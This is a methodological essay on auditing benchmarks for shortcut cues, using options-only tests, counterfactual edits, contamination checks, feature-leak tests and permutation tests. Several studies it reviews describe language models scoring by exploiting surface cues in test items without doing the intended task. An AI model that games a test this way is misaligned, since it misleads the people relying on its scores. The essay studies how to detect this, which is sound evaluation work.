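Pacchiardi and colleagues made the broadest comparison of this kind, using 19 benchmarks on subjects such as logic, law, moral judgement and metaphor. The logistic regression's kappa exceeded 0.6 on two of them, Corporate Lobbying (a legal reasoning task) and SpaceNLI (inferences about where things are). The researchers divided each benchmark's test items into those this classifier got right and those it got wrong, then scored 44 language models on both groups. A model that uses the classifier's cues should do better on the items the classifier got right.

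They tested this separately for each developer's models, using only the nine benchmarks with a kappa above 0.2. The p-value is the probability of seeing an advantage at least that large if the models were really no better on the predictable items. Testing eleven developers gives eleven chances of a fluke, so the researchers adjusted the p-values upwards:

| Developer | Models | Adjusted p-value |
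|---|---|---|
| Meta | 4 | 0.059 |
| OpenAI | 18 | 0.059 |
| Mistral AI | 2 | 0.089 |
| Writer | 2 | 0.089 |
| Anthropic | 4 | 0.158 |
| Aleph Alpha | 3 | 0.199 |
| 01.AI | 2 | 0.528 |
| Google | 2 | 0.541 |
| TII | 2 | 0.579 |
| AI21 Labs | 2 | 0.682 |
| Cohere | 2 | 0.682 |

None of these values is below the usual threshold of 0.05. Pacchiardi and colleagues treat values below 0.1 as moderate evidence, and the first four developers' values meet that criterion. The high values are weak evidence that the other models ignore the cues, because many of these developers had only two models, tested on five benchmarks.

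Pacchiardi and colleagues accept that the predictable items may simply be easier. They doubt it because easier items should have helped every developer's models, and only some developers' models show the pattern. This argument is not very strong, since the developers without the pattern are mostly those with little data. Some models also had a large advantage on benchmarks where the classifier did poorly. The items a poor classifier gets right are close to a random selection, so chance or difficulty must explain at least those cases.

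The language models scored about as high on benchmarks with strong cues as on those without, so the benchmarks with strong cues are not just the easy ones. The similar scores are also evidence against heavy reliance on the cues, which should have raised scores where the cues were strong. This evidence is weak, however, because the benchmarks differ in many other ways.

The newest models in the study date from early 2024. *BenchMarker* comes closest to repeating the study on later models, although it uses language models to find the predictable items instead of a classifier based on word counts. Models were much more accurate on items that a language model could answer from the options alone. But they were slightly less accurate than on other items when *BenchMarker* judged that an item contained a true shortcut, meaning that the language model had picked the right option without inferring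 the missing question. So items that a model can answer from partial input tend to be easier, but often for a reason other than a shortcut.

Suppose a model copies the cue's answer on a share c of items, regardless of their difficulty, and solves the rest with accuracy a. In an item-by-item comparison, it scores c + (1 − c)a where the cue is right and (1 − c)a where the cue is wrong, so the gap between the two scores is c. If the items where the cue is right are also easier, the gap will be larger than c. A narrow gap is therefore good evidence that the model rarely follows that cue, though it may still follow others that the classifier missed. A wide gap is only weak evidence that the model follows the cue, because a difference in difficulty could also produce it.

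### Withholding the question

Giving a language model only the answer options shows whether it can answer without the question. Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, tried this with four open models on MMLU, HellaSwag and ARC, a set of school science questions. The prompts included 5 to 25 solved examples, also without their questions. The models beat the majority baseline in 11 of 12 cases, and Llama 2 scored 58.5% on HellaSwag, where guessing gives 25%.

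The researchers then tested three explanations. The first was that the models had memorised the answer key. They gave each model the question but made all four options identical or blank, so that only a memory of the correct letter could help. Only one result was above the majority baseline, and just slightly. This test would miss a model that remembered the text of the answer but not its letter.

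The second explanation was that some options look right on their own. The models did worse on ARC and MMLU when they judged each option separately than when they were given all four together, so they must have been comparing the options on those benchmarks.

The third was that the models worked out the missing question. The researchers had each model write a question to fit the options and then answer it. This gave about the same accuracy as answering from the options directly, and the two methods tended to succeed on the same items (an average kappa of 0.32). On ARC, the researchers read 43 cases in which Llama 2 had written an answerable question and chosen the correct option. In 42% of these, its question meant the same as the original. Balepur and colleagues conclude that models sometimes infer the question, but not often enough to explain all of the models' success.

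*Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2025) tested 12 models on 1,000 questions each from ARC, MMLU and SuperGPQA, with no examples in the prompt. When shown only the answer options, all the models scored well above chance, and GPT-5 got 55.7% on ARC. Letting the models reason before answering helped significantly in 25 of 36 cases when they had the question, but in only 15 of 36 when they didn't. If reasoning mainly helped models find cues in the options, it should have helped at least as much without the question.

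The researchers also read 180 pieces of written reasoning by Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen3 on ARC. Some relied on shallow cues. In one, the model picked 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often, the models recalled relevant facts, ruled out false statements, noticed what the options had in common or guessed the question. Reasoning that used shallow cues was more likely to end in a wrong answer. When a model guessed the question, its guess matched the original 83% of the time if it chose the correct option and 9% of the time if it chose a wrong one.

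That difference is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model might pick an option for a shallow reason and then write a question to fit it. Such a question is more likely to match the original if the option happens to be right. Written reasoning may also leave out what determined the answer. Balepur and colleagues treat the reasoning as soft evidence, though it passed three checks. The models mostly gave the same answers with reasoning as without it, GPT-5 could predict their answers from the reasoning more than 90% of the time, and the models mentioned cues the researchers had planted, such as duplicate options, in their reasoning.

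In *Does Question Really Matter?*, Cao, Pan and colleagues (2026) attribute more of the accuracy models reach without seeing the question to leaked test items. They tested 17 open models on six benchmarks, using versions without chat training because chat models may refuse to answer without a question. InternLM-2.5-7B scored 74.9% on HellaSwag from the options alone and 89.2% on the full items. Shuffling the options made almost no difference, so the models were not relying on the answer's position.

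Cao and colleagues then replaced the wrong options with wrong options from other questions on the same subject. Qwen2-72B's score on MMLU fell from 48.8% to 35.3%, which they attribute to the model having memorised the original sets of options. But the replacement also breaks up any pattern among the options and makes the question harder to infer, either of which would also lower the score.

These experiments show only what a model can do when it sees nothing but the options. A model that guesses well without the question may still use the question when it is there. Subtracting the options-only score from the full score isn't enough to work out how many items the model solved properly. If it scores 90% on full items and 50% from the options alone, it may have solved 40% of the items properly, or 90%, or any share in between.

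### Withholding the options

A researcher can instead keep the question and take away the options. Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, did this with 27 models, including OpenAI's o3, on 15 benchmarks. They compared the share of correct answers when the model saw the options before reasoning (A) with the share when it had to write its own answer (F). With k options, their measure of how much a model gains from the options is:

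E = (A − 1/k) − F × (k − 1)/k

This accounts for lucky guesses. Suppose a model answers 60% of questions correctly without options and 90% with four options. If it guessed at random whenever it didn't know the answer, it would score 70% with the options, so E is the 20-point difference between 70% and 90%.

Models with more than about 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 points higher with the options than without them, and the reasoning models generally had the highest values of E. One benign explanation is that a model makes a small error, gets a result that isn't on the list and picks the nearest option. This accounted for only about 23% of the cases where a reasoning model was right with the options and wrong without them. The gap may also include some correct answers that the grading program did not recognise, although the researchers tried to exclude questions that the program couldn't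 grade.

The options were less useful without the question. Qwen3-32B, the best model in this condition, scored 13 points above chance. Most of the gain must therefore come from using the options and the question together, for example by substituting each option into an equation to see which one works. This is a shortcut if the test is meant to measure solving equations from scratch, but it takes some mathematics, and a random forest trained on word counts could not do it.

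In another version, the researchers replaced one option in each item with a statement that no other option was correct. On four-option items, this was the right answer a quarter of the time. Models that had reasoned before seeing the options scored 2 to 15 points lower than with the original options. DeepSeek R1 (70B) chose the statement in only 58% of the cases where it was right. Raman and colleagues conclude that multiple-choice scores are a good guide to what a model can do without options only if the model has to finish reasoning before it sees them.

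This design comes closer to showing what a model does on the real test, because the model is always given the question. However, it measures the total value of the options, so it can't separate surface cues from legitimate help. *Choices Speak Louder than Questions* proposes the complementary measure, which holds the options fixed and calculates how much adding the question changes the model's probabilities for them.

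### Making the cue point to the wrong answer

The most direct test is to change an item so that its correct answer is different but the cue is the same. A model that follows the cue will then give the wrong answer.

Niven and Kao (2019) give the best-known example in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*. Each item in their benchmark has a claim, a reason and two possible assumptions, and the model must choose the assumption under which the reason supports the claim. In one item, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The correct assumption is that other search engines don't redirect to Google, and the wrong one is that they all do.

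BERT's best score was 77%, three points below the average for people without training in the task. But when the researchers trained and tested it on the assumptions alone, without the claim or the reason, its best score was still 71%. One cue was the word "not", which occurred in only one of the two assumptions in 64% of the items. The assumption containing it was correct in 61% of those items. A program that used this cue and guessed on the other items would be right about 57% of the time, so BERT must have used other cues too.

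Niven and Kao then added a mirrored copy of each item. They negated the claim, changing it to "Google is a harmful monopoly", so that the other assumption became correct. A model that uses only the assumptions chooses the same one both times, so it gets exactly one of the two items right. After training on the original items, BERT had a best score of 53% and a median of 50% on the mirrored benchmark. This result supports the researchers' conclusion that cues account for all of BERT's success.

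When BERT also trained on mirrored items, it scored above chance again. Niven and Kao attribute this to cues in the combination of claim and assumption, which mirroring doesn't remove. BERT had trained on only 1,210 items full of these cues, so the result is now mainly of historical interest. It shows that a model can owe its whole score to cues, but not how often current models do.

Srikanth and Rudinger ran a similar test and got a different result. They took items that a model that hadn't seen the context, or a bag-of-words classifier, had got right, and rewrote the context of 600 by hand. For example, one SNLI hypothesis is that a little girl is riding her ox in a desert. They changed the premise from her walking an ox through a green field to her riding it across the Sahara, which made the hypothesis true instead of false.

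The bag-of-words classifier got 16% of the edited SNLI items right. RoBERTa, a successor to BERT that the researchers had trained on the unedited data, got between 76% and 90% right for five of the six possible label changes, and 42% for the sixth, from "neither" to "implied". RoBERTa therefore usually answered correctly despite the cue, but the researchers found a small group of items on which it still gave the old answer with high confidence.

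The two benchmarks differ in how much the rest of the item adds. On Niven and Kao's benchmark, adding the claim and the reason raised BERT's best score by only six points. On SNLI, adding the premise raised RoBERTa's accuracy from 70% to 91%, and RoBERTa had several hundred thousand examples to learn how to use the premise. When a partial-input baseline nearly matches the full model, there is more reason to suspect that the full model ignores the rest of the input. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) covered more tasks, as well as models that learn from examples in the prompt, and found that some models rely on partial input, depending on the task and the data.

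Editing items by hand is slow and can make them harder. In *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, Balepur and Rudinger (2024) avoided this by recombining existing questions. They looked for pairs in which the right answer to each question was a wrong option for the other. If "the sun" answers one question and "the rain" answers the other, both questions can have those two options. A model that ignores the questions can't beat 50% on such pairs, whatever cues the options contain.

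They made 820 questions this way from six sets of common-sense questions, and tested 12 open models from 2024 or earlier. The models ranked in nearly the same order as on the original questions. Kendall's tau between the two rankings was 0.88 with five examples in the prompt and 0.91 with ten. Kendall's tau is the share of pairs of models in the same order in both rankings minus the share in the opposite order. For 12 models, 0.88 means that about 62 of the 66 pairs kept their order.

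Balepur and Rudinger conclude that cues in the options are not the main reason for any of these models' ranks. That seems right, but the ranking would also stay the same if all the models relied on the cues to a similar extent. Comparing accuracies on the two sets can't show whether they did, because the new questions have two options and the originals had up to eight.

There is less evidence of this kind about the models of 2025 and 2026. In one example from Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, the question asks whether a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan or a glass bottle best demonstrates a reaction that gives off heat. Gemini 2.5 Pro, shown only the four options, picked the engine, the correct answer, because it was the only item not found in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model picked the bottle as the odd one out and was wrong. Because the model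 never saw the question, the example doesn't show that it would ignore the question on the real test.

*DecisionPivot*'s groups of nearly identical items are a better test of recent models. GLM-5.3's high score on whole groups can't come from a cue that the items in a group share. Researchers could also test large models on Namjoo and colleagues' reversed version of TruthfulQA.

To test whether a current model uses the cue that the random forest found in a benchmark, a researcher could create two sets of edited items. The edits in the first set would make the cue point to the wrong answer, while edits of the same size in the second would leave it pointing to the right one. If the sets are otherwise equally difficult, the gap between the model's scores estimates c, the share of items on which it follows the cue. The second set is needed because unfamiliar wording can lower a score even when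 the model isn't using the cue.

### How a model could learn the cues

A claim that a large model uses a benchmark's cues zero-shot should include an account of how it learned them.

One possibility is contamination, meaning that the benchmark's items were in the model's training data. Cao and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on the test items from 15 of MMLU's subjects, and its score on those subjects when given only the answer options rose from 30.8% to 63.1%. Contamination can therefore produce high scores without the model seeing the questions, but this result doesn't show that it did so in released models.

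Contamination can also let a model memorise the answers. Testing the model on new items from the same generator can separate memorised answers from learned cues, because only the cues will help with new items. This test can't show whether the model learned those cues from the leaked items or from somewhere else.

Cao and colleagues propose using options-only success to detect contamination, and report an F1 of 0.80 for identifying which items a model had trained on. However, all the items it had trained on came from HellaSwag, and all the others came from MMLU. Training on 5,000 HellaSwag items would also teach the model HellaSwag's general cues, which would help it on items it had never seen. The method may therefore have detected which benchmark an item came from. A fairer test would include HellaSwag items that the model had not trained on.

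A model can also learn cues from training on similar items, even without a leak. In the MMLU experiment, the score from the options alone also rose on 15 subjects that the researchers had kept out of training, from 27.7% to 36.5%. Cao and colleagues emphasise that this gain is much smaller than the one on the leaked subjects, but it is still almost nine points, and the model can't have got it by memorising the items. In the same experiment on CMMLU, a Chinese benchmark, the gain on the held-out subjects was only 2.4 points, so cues carry over between subjects more in some benchmarks than in others.

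Developers often train models on questions and answers in the style of popular benchmarks, which may teach the models to rely on the same cues on a larger scale. The effect can be much larger if the training items come from the benchmark's own generator, as it was for the video model that Brown and colleagues fine-tuned on new questions from VSI-Bench's templates.

Examples in the prompt are the third source. Even a few can show how long correct answers usually are or how they begin, and Gemini 1.5 Pro may have learned the original TruthfulQA's cues this way. When *Artifacts or Abduction* appeared in early 2024, researchers had seen language models beat chance without being shown the question only when the prompt contained examples. The later zero-shot results show that models can do this without examples, at least on popular benchmarks that have been public for years.

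A benchmark designer can prevent contamination by keeping the items private, and can leave examples out of the prompt. Training on similar items is harder to rule out, because few developers publish their training data. Such training is least likely when the items come from a new generator whose program and output have both stayed private. A model that does well zero-shot on those items may still have benefited from cues that match its general tendencies, such as choosing the longest option, but it could not have learned the cues peculiar to that generator.

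## How to run the check, and how it goes wrong

A designer who keeps a generator private can also audit its output before release, when they can remove a cue by changing some code instead of withdrawing a published benchmark. Most of the work is avoiding errors that make a sound benchmark look broken or a broken one look sound.

### Choose features that cannot solve the task

The designer should first write down the target capability and the features that a system could compute without that capability. Otherwise, it is tempting to decide afterwards that whatever features the forest used were legitimate.

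The check starts with the features that are easiest to compute: the length of each part of the item, counts of elements such as premises and negations, the position of important parts, and word frequencies. Position is easy to overlook. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) examines tests in which a model has to name the step where an AI agent's attempt at a task went wrong. On one of them, τ-bench, replaying the attempts confirmed a decisive step for only 11.1% of failures. The rest are labeled by convention. When few failures in a test have a decisive step, the label is nearly always the point where the agent gave up, so a rule that always names the last step is almost always right. Among failures with a confirmed step, the labels fall in the middle of the attempt, and position predicts them little better than guessing.

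The next features to try are the generator's parameters, such as the template, the difficulty setting and the number of irrelevant facts. They can reveal a dependence on the label that word counts miss. But the evaluated model never sees these parameters, so they should be tested in a separate run. For instance, if the program wrote all the "yes" items first, item numbers predict the answer perfectly, but this does no harm if the model sees the items one at a time without their numbers.

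The check is meaningless if one of the features gives away the answer. In the reachability puzzles, a forest given the length of the shortest path to the target would get every puzzle right, however well the designer had balanced everything else. A useful test for each feature is whether someone could compute it without knowing what the question asks.

### Keep related items together

Generated items come in families that share a scene, a template or a source document. If a random split puts members of one family in different folds, the forest can recognise the family and reuse what it learned from the other members. Grouped folds prevent this by keeping each family in one fold. On VSI-Bench, grouping by scene lowered the forest's score from 43.0 to 38.8, removing nearly half of its lead over the frequency baseline. On CV-Bench, Brown and colleagues found that grouping made almost no difference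 (56.1 and 55.7).

Random folds estimate what a model could score after seeing other questions about the same scenes, for example because part of the test set leaked. Grouped folds estimate what it could score after training on the generator's output for other scenes. The grouped score is safer to cite because training on similar data is common and hard to rule out.

Grouping can also be too coarse. Suppose a benchmark has five templates, each with a different cue, and each fold holds one template. The forest is always tested on a template it has never seen, so it may score at chance even though each template's cue predicts the answer. A designer can catch this by also running the check within each template.

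### Test the features for leaks

Many useful features are statistics about other items, such as the average size of the dishwashers in the training folds. Even if the code calculates these statistics only from the training folds, a feature leak can still occur if it uses the held-out item's answer to choose which statistic to look up. The current version of the paper by Brown and colleagues lists features of this kind for CV-Bench. One is how often the item's correct answer was also the correct answer for the same pair of objects in the training folds. Another is whether the item's correct answer is the most common one in the training folds. If the only possible answers are "left" and "right" and "left" is more common, this second feature is 1 for every "left" item and 0 for every "right" item, which gives the classifier the correct answer.

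Brown and colleagues use a label-invariance rule to keep features that depend on held-out answers out of all the forest scores they report. The researcher shuffles the answers of the held-out items, leaves the training items alone, and recomputes the features. Every held-out item's features must stay exactly the same.

The rule also catches the common text-classification mistake of picking the words most strongly associated with the labels before splitting the data, because shuffling the held-out answers would change which words get picked. The rule doesn't catch a column that records the answer separately, such as a "path exists" setting saved by the generator, because shuffling the labels doesn't change that column. Someone still has to read through the list of features to find columns like this.

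An earlier version of the same paper reported very different figures:

| Benchmark and classifier | Earlier version | Current version |
|---|---|---|
| CV-Bench, random forest | 75.5 | 56.1 |
| CV-Bench, fine-tuned language model | 73.4 | 60.3 |
| VSI-Bench, random forest | 43.5 | 43.0 |
| VSI-Bench, fine-tuned language model | 56.4 | 42.7 |

In the earlier version, the forest beat the language model on CV-Bench, and Brown and colleagues credited carefully engineered features. A feature leak could plausibly explain some of the forest's 19-point drop, but not all of it, because the language model used no engineered features and also dropped, by 13 points. The stated chance level for CV-Bench rose from 33.3 to 41.8, so the scoring method must have changed as well. The earlier version's feature list also omits the features that use the held-out answer, so it is uncertain whether they contributed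 to the 75.5.

A related mistake makes the score too low. If an object occurs only once in the training folds, its average size there is the answer to that one question. The forest then learns to rely too heavily on such averages and does worse on new items. Calculating each training item's statistics from the other training items avoids this.

### Remove duplicates and score every system alike

In 2023, a text classifier built on gzip, an ordinary file-compression program, attracted wide attention because it seemed to beat BERT on several data sets. The method, introduced in *Low-Resource Text Classification* (2023), relies on the fact that two similar texts compress better together than two unrelated ones. If C(x) is the compressed length of text x, and xy is the two texts joined together, the distance between them is:

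(C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))) / max(C(x), C(y))

The program finds the two training texts nearest to a new text and gives it their label.

If the two neighbours have different labels, there is a tie. The researchers' code counted a tie as correct whenever either label was right, an error that Ken Schutte pointed out in a blog post. Opitz (2023), in *Gzip versus bag-of-words for text classification*, recalculated the scores as if the program had broken ties at random, and compared them with BERT and with a linear classifier trained on weighted word counts. These are the accuracies:

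| Data set | gzip, lenient scoring | gzip, fair scoring | BERT | Word counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kinyarwanda news | 89.1% | 82.8% | 83.8% | 88.9% |
| Kirundi news | 90.5% | 80.7% | 87.9% | 89.9% |
| Swahili news | 92.7% | 84.2% | 89.7% | 89.9% |
| Average of seven data sets | 82.0% | 73.0% | 88.1% | 87.8% |

With fair scoring, gzip loses to BERT on all three news data sets where it had seemed to win. Breaking ties at random picks the right label in half of the ties that include it, so the nine-point fall in the average means that about 18% of the texts were such ties.

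On an eighth data set, DengueFilipino, gzip had scored 99.8%. Opitz left it out of the averages because its test and training data appeared to be identical. A user of Hugging Face, a site that hosts data sets, raised the problem there (selfhwa, in *Test data split maybe wrong?*), and the discussion traced it to a bug in the loading script, for which a fix exists. With identical data, every test text had its own copy as its nearest neighbour. The right label was therefore nearly always among the two neighbours' labels, and lenient scoring counted that as correct. Fair scoring lowered the result to 85.1%, but using only the nearest neighbour raised it back to 99.9%, so fixing the scoring alone would not have dealt with the duplicates.

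Even after the corrections, plain word counts did almost as well as BERT. Most of these tasks involve identifying a text's topic, and counting words is a reasonable way to do that, so the result is not a sign of a flaw in the data.

A designer can avoid both errors by searching for exact and near copies before splitting the items, and by setting the scoring rules in advance. The rules should cover ties and unreadable answers and be the same for the simple classifier and the large model.

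### Use a measure that ignores the majority

A classifier that has learned nothing can still have high accuracy if one label is much more common than the others. On SelfCheckGPT, a set of 1,908 statements labelled by whether a language model had made them up, *Judging by the Cover* reached 72.7% accuracy with its six surface features. Always choosing the more common label does about as well, and the AUC was only 0.580. The 75.0% accuracy on OpenBookQA has the same explanation.

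Results on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about passages, show how misleading accuracy can be. Removing the features that measure length and style lowered the AUC from 0.525 to 0.500, which is no better than guessing, but raised accuracy from 61.8% to 62.1%. Accuracy rose because the classifier, without its only useful information, gave the more common answer more consistently.

The AUC can also be close to chance even when a cue gives away some of the answers. A cue that identifies 5% of the "yes" items with certainty, and reveals nothing about the others, gives an AUC of only about 0.525, but a designer would still want to know about it. Looking at the items on which the classifier is most confident will usually reveal such a cue. This is one reason researchers in membership inference report how many members an attack catches at a very low error rate.

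### Work out what the sample can show

The standard error of an accuracy p measured on n independent items is √(p(1 − p)/n). With 400 held-out items and a chance level of 50%, it is √(0.25/400), or 2.5 percentage points. A score of 55% is two standard errors above chance, which is borderline. The 95% interval around it runs from about 50% to 60%, so the benchmark might have no cue or one worth removing.

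A small sample is also likely to miss a real cue. If the features allow 55% accuracy, a test on 400 items will detect this only about half the time at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting it 80% of the time takes nearly 800 items. A generator can easily produce that many, but a benchmark written by hand may be too small.

These figures assume that the items are independent. If 400 items are really 40 groups of ten near-copies, they are hardly more informative than 40 independent items, and the standard error could be as high as 7.9 points. *Judging by the Cover* addresses this with a cluster bootstrap, which draws whole question pairs at random with replacement, recalculates the score, and repeats this many times to see how much the score varies.

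### Shuffle the labels

A permutation test shows what score the whole procedure would produce if the features were unrelated to the labels. The researcher shuffles the labels of all the items, repeats the training and cross-validation, and records the score. After many shuffles, the p-value is (1 + the number of shuffled scores at least as high as the real one) / (1 + the number of shuffles). The test needs no formula for the standard error, and it accounts for effects of cross-validation that a formula would leave out.

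The shuffling has to preserve the benchmark's structure. Each TruthfulQA pair has one true and one false answer, so *Judging by the Cover* swaps the labels within randomly chosen pairs. Shuffling the labels freely would create pairs with two true answers, which never occur in the benchmark. Over 10,000 shuffles, the AUC averaged 0.497 with a standard deviation of 0.017. The real AUC of 0.715 is about 13 standard deviations higher, and the p-value of 0.0001 is the lowest that 10,000 shuffles can give.

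With enough examples, even a trivial cue can give a small p-value. On PIQA, which has 3,676 answers, the AUC was only 0.509, but the p-value was 0.021. On RTE, which has 277 sentence pairs, the AUC was exactly 0.500, but the interval ran from 0.435 to 0.571. RTE could therefore have as strong a cue as *Adversarial NLI*, which scored 0.559.

Trying many sets of features makes false alarms more likely. If a researcher tests 20 independent sets on a benchmark with no cues, the chance that at least one passes the 5% significance level is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. With 400 items, the best of the 20 will score nearly 55% on average. One solution is to try all 20 sets on each shuffle and use the best shuffled score for comparison. An easier solution for a designer with a generator is to choose the features on one batch of items and calculate the final score on a new one.

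Tuning the forest adds more attempts for little benefit. Brown and colleagues varied the number of trees from 200 to 2,000 and changed their maximum depth, but the ranking of VSI-Bench's questions by how easy they were to answer blind barely changed (a rank correlation of at least 0.990).

### Don't treat a low score as clearance

A score at chance level doesn't prove that a benchmark has no cues, as the code-word example in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* showed. The same paper has a simpler example that uses three copies of every SNLI item, one with each label. In each copy, the name of the label replaces the premise. A classifier given only the hypothesis can't beat guessing, since each hypothesis occurs once with every label, but a model given the whole item can get the answer from the premise.

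A classifier given only the premise would expose that trick, but real data can also contain cues that depend on the two sentences together. BERT labelled 70.1% of SNLI items correctly from the hypothesis alone. Adding the last noun of the premise raised this to 74.6%, which amounts to solving 15% of the items that had seemed to require the premise. For example, BERT learned that a boy isn't crying if the premise ends in "camera", because the children near cameras in its training data were smiling. The researchers call such patterns artifacts because one noun looks useless to a person. Some of the gain may be legitimate, since people tend to smile for photographs.

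Different classifiers also flag different items as having cues. The VSI-Bench sets compared earlier differed in size, but the overlap is just as poor when Qwen2-7B and the random forest each select 200 questions. The two sets share about 19 questions, compared with about 8 expected by chance. This may be partly because Brown and colleagues ranked questions for the forest by its score alone but for Qwen2-7B by how much training helped, so questions Qwen2-7B could already answer ranked low. But even replacing Qwen2-7B with Llama 3 8B changed about 40% of the top 1,000 questions.

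A designer can make a low score more informative by planting a cue. For example, they can add an irrelevant word to 60% of the "yes" items and 40% of the "no" items. A classifier can then reach 60% accuracy from that word alone. If it still scores at chance, either the classifier is too weak or the sample is too small, and its result on the original items doesn't mean much.

Wang and colleagues give enough detail for readers to judge their low scores on CheckMIABench. They name the classifiers and text representations, and report training on 4,000 texts of each label and testing on 1,000 of each. The highest AUC was 0.505, with a standard error of 0.013. That rules out an AUC much above 0.53 for those classifiers, though not for stronger ones.

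### What to report

Readers need the following to interpret a simple classifier's score:

- the features, how the researcher computed them, and how many other sets the researcher tried
- the number of labelled training items, ideally with a learning curve
- the way the items were split, and what each group has in common
- the chance level and the majority baseline
- the held-out score with its interval, and the p-value from a permutation test
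- the importance of each feature
- the large model's score on the same items, under the same scoring rules, and whether it had seen any examples

Which system scores higher can depend on the number of training items. Opitz found that word counts and BERT did equally well on Swahili news with the full training data, but with only five examples per category, word counts scored 63.9% and BERT 39.6%.

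Feature importances are hard to interpret when features overlap. On TruthfulQA, removing the feature for an opening negation left the AUC almost unchanged at 0.714, because the count of negation words carries the same information. Removing both lowered it to 0.592, so it is better to remove related features together. If a single feature has an importance close to 1, that is a reason to check that feature for a leak. Brown and colleagues note that importances explain the forest's predictions but don't faithfully describe how a large model answers.

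Comparing results item by item reveals more about the large model than comparing total scores. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) expresses the difference in accuracy between a model and a simple predictor as gains minus losses. Gains are the share of items that only the model gets right, and losses are the share that only the predictor gets right. Suppose a forest and a large model both score 85%. If they fail on the same items, gains and losses are both zero. The model may be following the forest's cues, or the items they both miss may be hard. If they fail on entirely different items, gains and losses are both 15%. The model is then right every time the forest's cues point to the wrong answer, so it can't be relying on those cues.
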